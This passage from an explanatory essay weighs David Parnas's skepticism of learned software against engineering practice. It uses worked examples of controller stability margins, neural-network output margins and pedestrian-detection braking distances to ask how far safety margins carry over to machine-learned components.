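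Waymo's record is evidence against applying Parnas's rule strictly. Its cars depend on learned components, yet by the company's estimate they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A ban would probably have led to more injuries. But most of that evidence comes from miles driven after Waymo put the cars on public roads. The company had to rely much more on judgement when it first removed the human driver, and the rule governs what engineers may do at that point.

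Parnas also complains that learning replaces analysis of the problem. In his 2018 slides he calls AI, in one of its meanings, "a lazy way to solve a problem". In his 2017 column he describes a study of temperature control in buildings. An AI program monitored each room and heated or cooled it as needed. Experienced engineers instead modelled how heat moved through the building, including the effects of sunlight and the direction the building faced. Their system kept temperatures steadier and used energy more efficiently. He does not give figures or name the study.

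Some failures of learned systems fit his description. The researchers who trained Covid detectors on children's scans had not analysed how their healthy and ill cases differed, and the engine project's developers had not examined their assumption about noise. Questar is a counterexample. Learning made it possible for its developers to skip such analysis, but they used decades of clinical knowledge to decide what the network should receive.

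There are also problems that nobody has managed to analyse in the way Parnas wants. He recalls that early AI researchers asked people how they told an 8 from a B, and that the rules people gave consistently failed when programmers tried them. In such cases he advises changing the problem. One research laboratory could not build a robot that found tools in a heap, so it had workers hand each tool to the robot, which remembered where it put them. A carmaker could likewise have its cars stop for any object in the road without trying to recognise it, though they would also stop for plastic bags. A hospital cannot so easily change the problem of finding a tumour in a scan.

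Parnas also underestimated how well learning would work. In 2017 he wrote that websites could keep programs out by asking visitors to read distorted letters, because computers had not solved character recognition. Learned programs now read such letters well. Their success undermines his view of what the methods can do, but not his argument about trust, which concerns programs that usually work. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reply to a reader's letter, he says he is concerned about programs that do not rest on solid mathematical models.

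Parnas also takes the application into account. He considers AI harmless where a wrong answer is acceptable, as with a personal assistant that sometimes misunderstands, but urges hesitation where the answer is important. He disagrees with the Aston researchers mainly about what to do in those important cases.

### Rules of thumb in control engineering

Nabney and colleagues answered this kind of objection 20 years before Parnas's column. They pointed out that engineers already use rules of thumb in safety-critical systems. Control theory can prove that a controller is stable, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and the model is never exact. Engineers therefore keep well away from the limits the theory predicts.

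A simple speed controller shows how this works. Once a second, it measures the error e between the wanted speed and the actual speed, and adjusts the throttle in proportion to ke, where k is a setting that the engineer chooses. If the vehicle responds with strength g, the error a second later is

(1 − kg)e.

The error shrinks if kg is between 0 and 2, and grows if kg is above 2. Suppose the engineer's model gives g = 1. In theory any k between 0 and 2 is stable, but with k = 1.8 the controller becomes unstable if the true g is above about 1.11. With k = 0.5, it stays stable until g reaches 4. The tradeoff for this margin is a slower response, since the controller removes only half of the error each second.

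Setting k to a quarter of the limit is a rule of thumb, as Nabney and colleagues say, and no theorem supports that exact fraction. But the theory gives the limit and shows which direction is safe. The engineer can also measure g on several vehicles, loaded and empty, to see how wrong the model might be. These are major advantages over a team that has only a test score and an intuition that the score is high enough.

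In his 1985 essays, Parnas explained why such margins work for many physical machines but not for software. Engineers can describe these machines with continuous functions, so within the normal operating range a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Testing that the parts stay within that range is then enough to rule out surprises. In software, a small change in the input can change the output abruptly. A program that stores a count as a signed 16-bit integer might work perfectly up to 32,767 and fail at 32,768, and a tester could not predict the failure from its behaviour at 32,000.

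Nabney and colleagues also limited their argument by calling it undesirable to rely on rules of thumb in applications that need the highest levels of integrity, although some standards tolerated this. Their comparison shows that judgement is a normal part of engineering, but not that judgement about a learned system is equally well supported.

### Margins for learned systems

By Parnas's criterion, neural networks should have an advantage over conventional programs, because most of them compute continuous functions. For example, the output of the two-neuron network that classifies objects by their height-to-width ratio x changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, and the network reports a pedestrian when the output is above 0.5. At x = 3.5 the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold. This gives a provable margin of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and no smaller change in x can alter the answer.

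A network's margin protects against small disturbances but not against having learned the wrong thing. At x = 4, the same network mistakes a person standing side-on for a vehicle. Its output there is 0, and the wrong answer has the same margin of 0.25 as the right one. A controller's margin is more useful because the theory defines the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, whereas a network's boundary comes from training and may be in the wrong place.

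The margin can also be tiny when there are many inputs. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the output changes by only 0.01 for each unit of change in any one of them. If every number moves by 1/255, too little for a person to notice, and all the effects add up, the output changes by 150,000 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. The function's continuity is little help if a change of that size can reverse the answer.

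Developers sometimes try to create a margin in the test score, for example by requiring 99% accuracy where 95% would do. This covers chance errors in the test and slightly harder conditions, but not a large change in conditions, and there is no theory of how large a change to expect. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained lost more than 50 points of accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs, so an extra four points would have made little difference. In the controller, g measures how far the vehicle departs from the model, but nobody has an equivalent number for how far next winter's streets will depart from a set of test pictures.

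The set of inputs that resemble the training data is a closer equivalent to an operating range. Nabney and colleagues distinguish regions where training examples are dense enough to constrain the network's behaviour from regions where they are sparse and its outputs are unreliable. They recommend monitoring for inputs from the sparse regions. Parnas also wants programs to warn users when an input is outside the program's domain, so the two sides agree on the aim, but it is difficult to achieve. Questar had no such monitor, and its error bars, which should have widened on unfamiliar data, failed on new recordings. A network that has learned a shortcut can also be wrong on inputs that closely resemble its training data.

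The best safety margins are often outside the learned component. Suppose a car's detector can detect a pedestrian from 20 metres away and processes ten frames a second, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves less than half a second, or four frames, to detect the pedestrian. At 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 5 metres, which leaves 18 frames. The slower car can therefore tolerate many more missed frames, and an engineer can use physics to calculate how many.

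This margin resembles the controller's, since the engineer gives up some speed to protect against an imperfect component. But as with the runway program, the engineer must find out how the misses cluster and decide which clothes and weather to test. If dark clothing or fog makes the detector miss the pedestrian in every frame, the extra 14 frames do not help.
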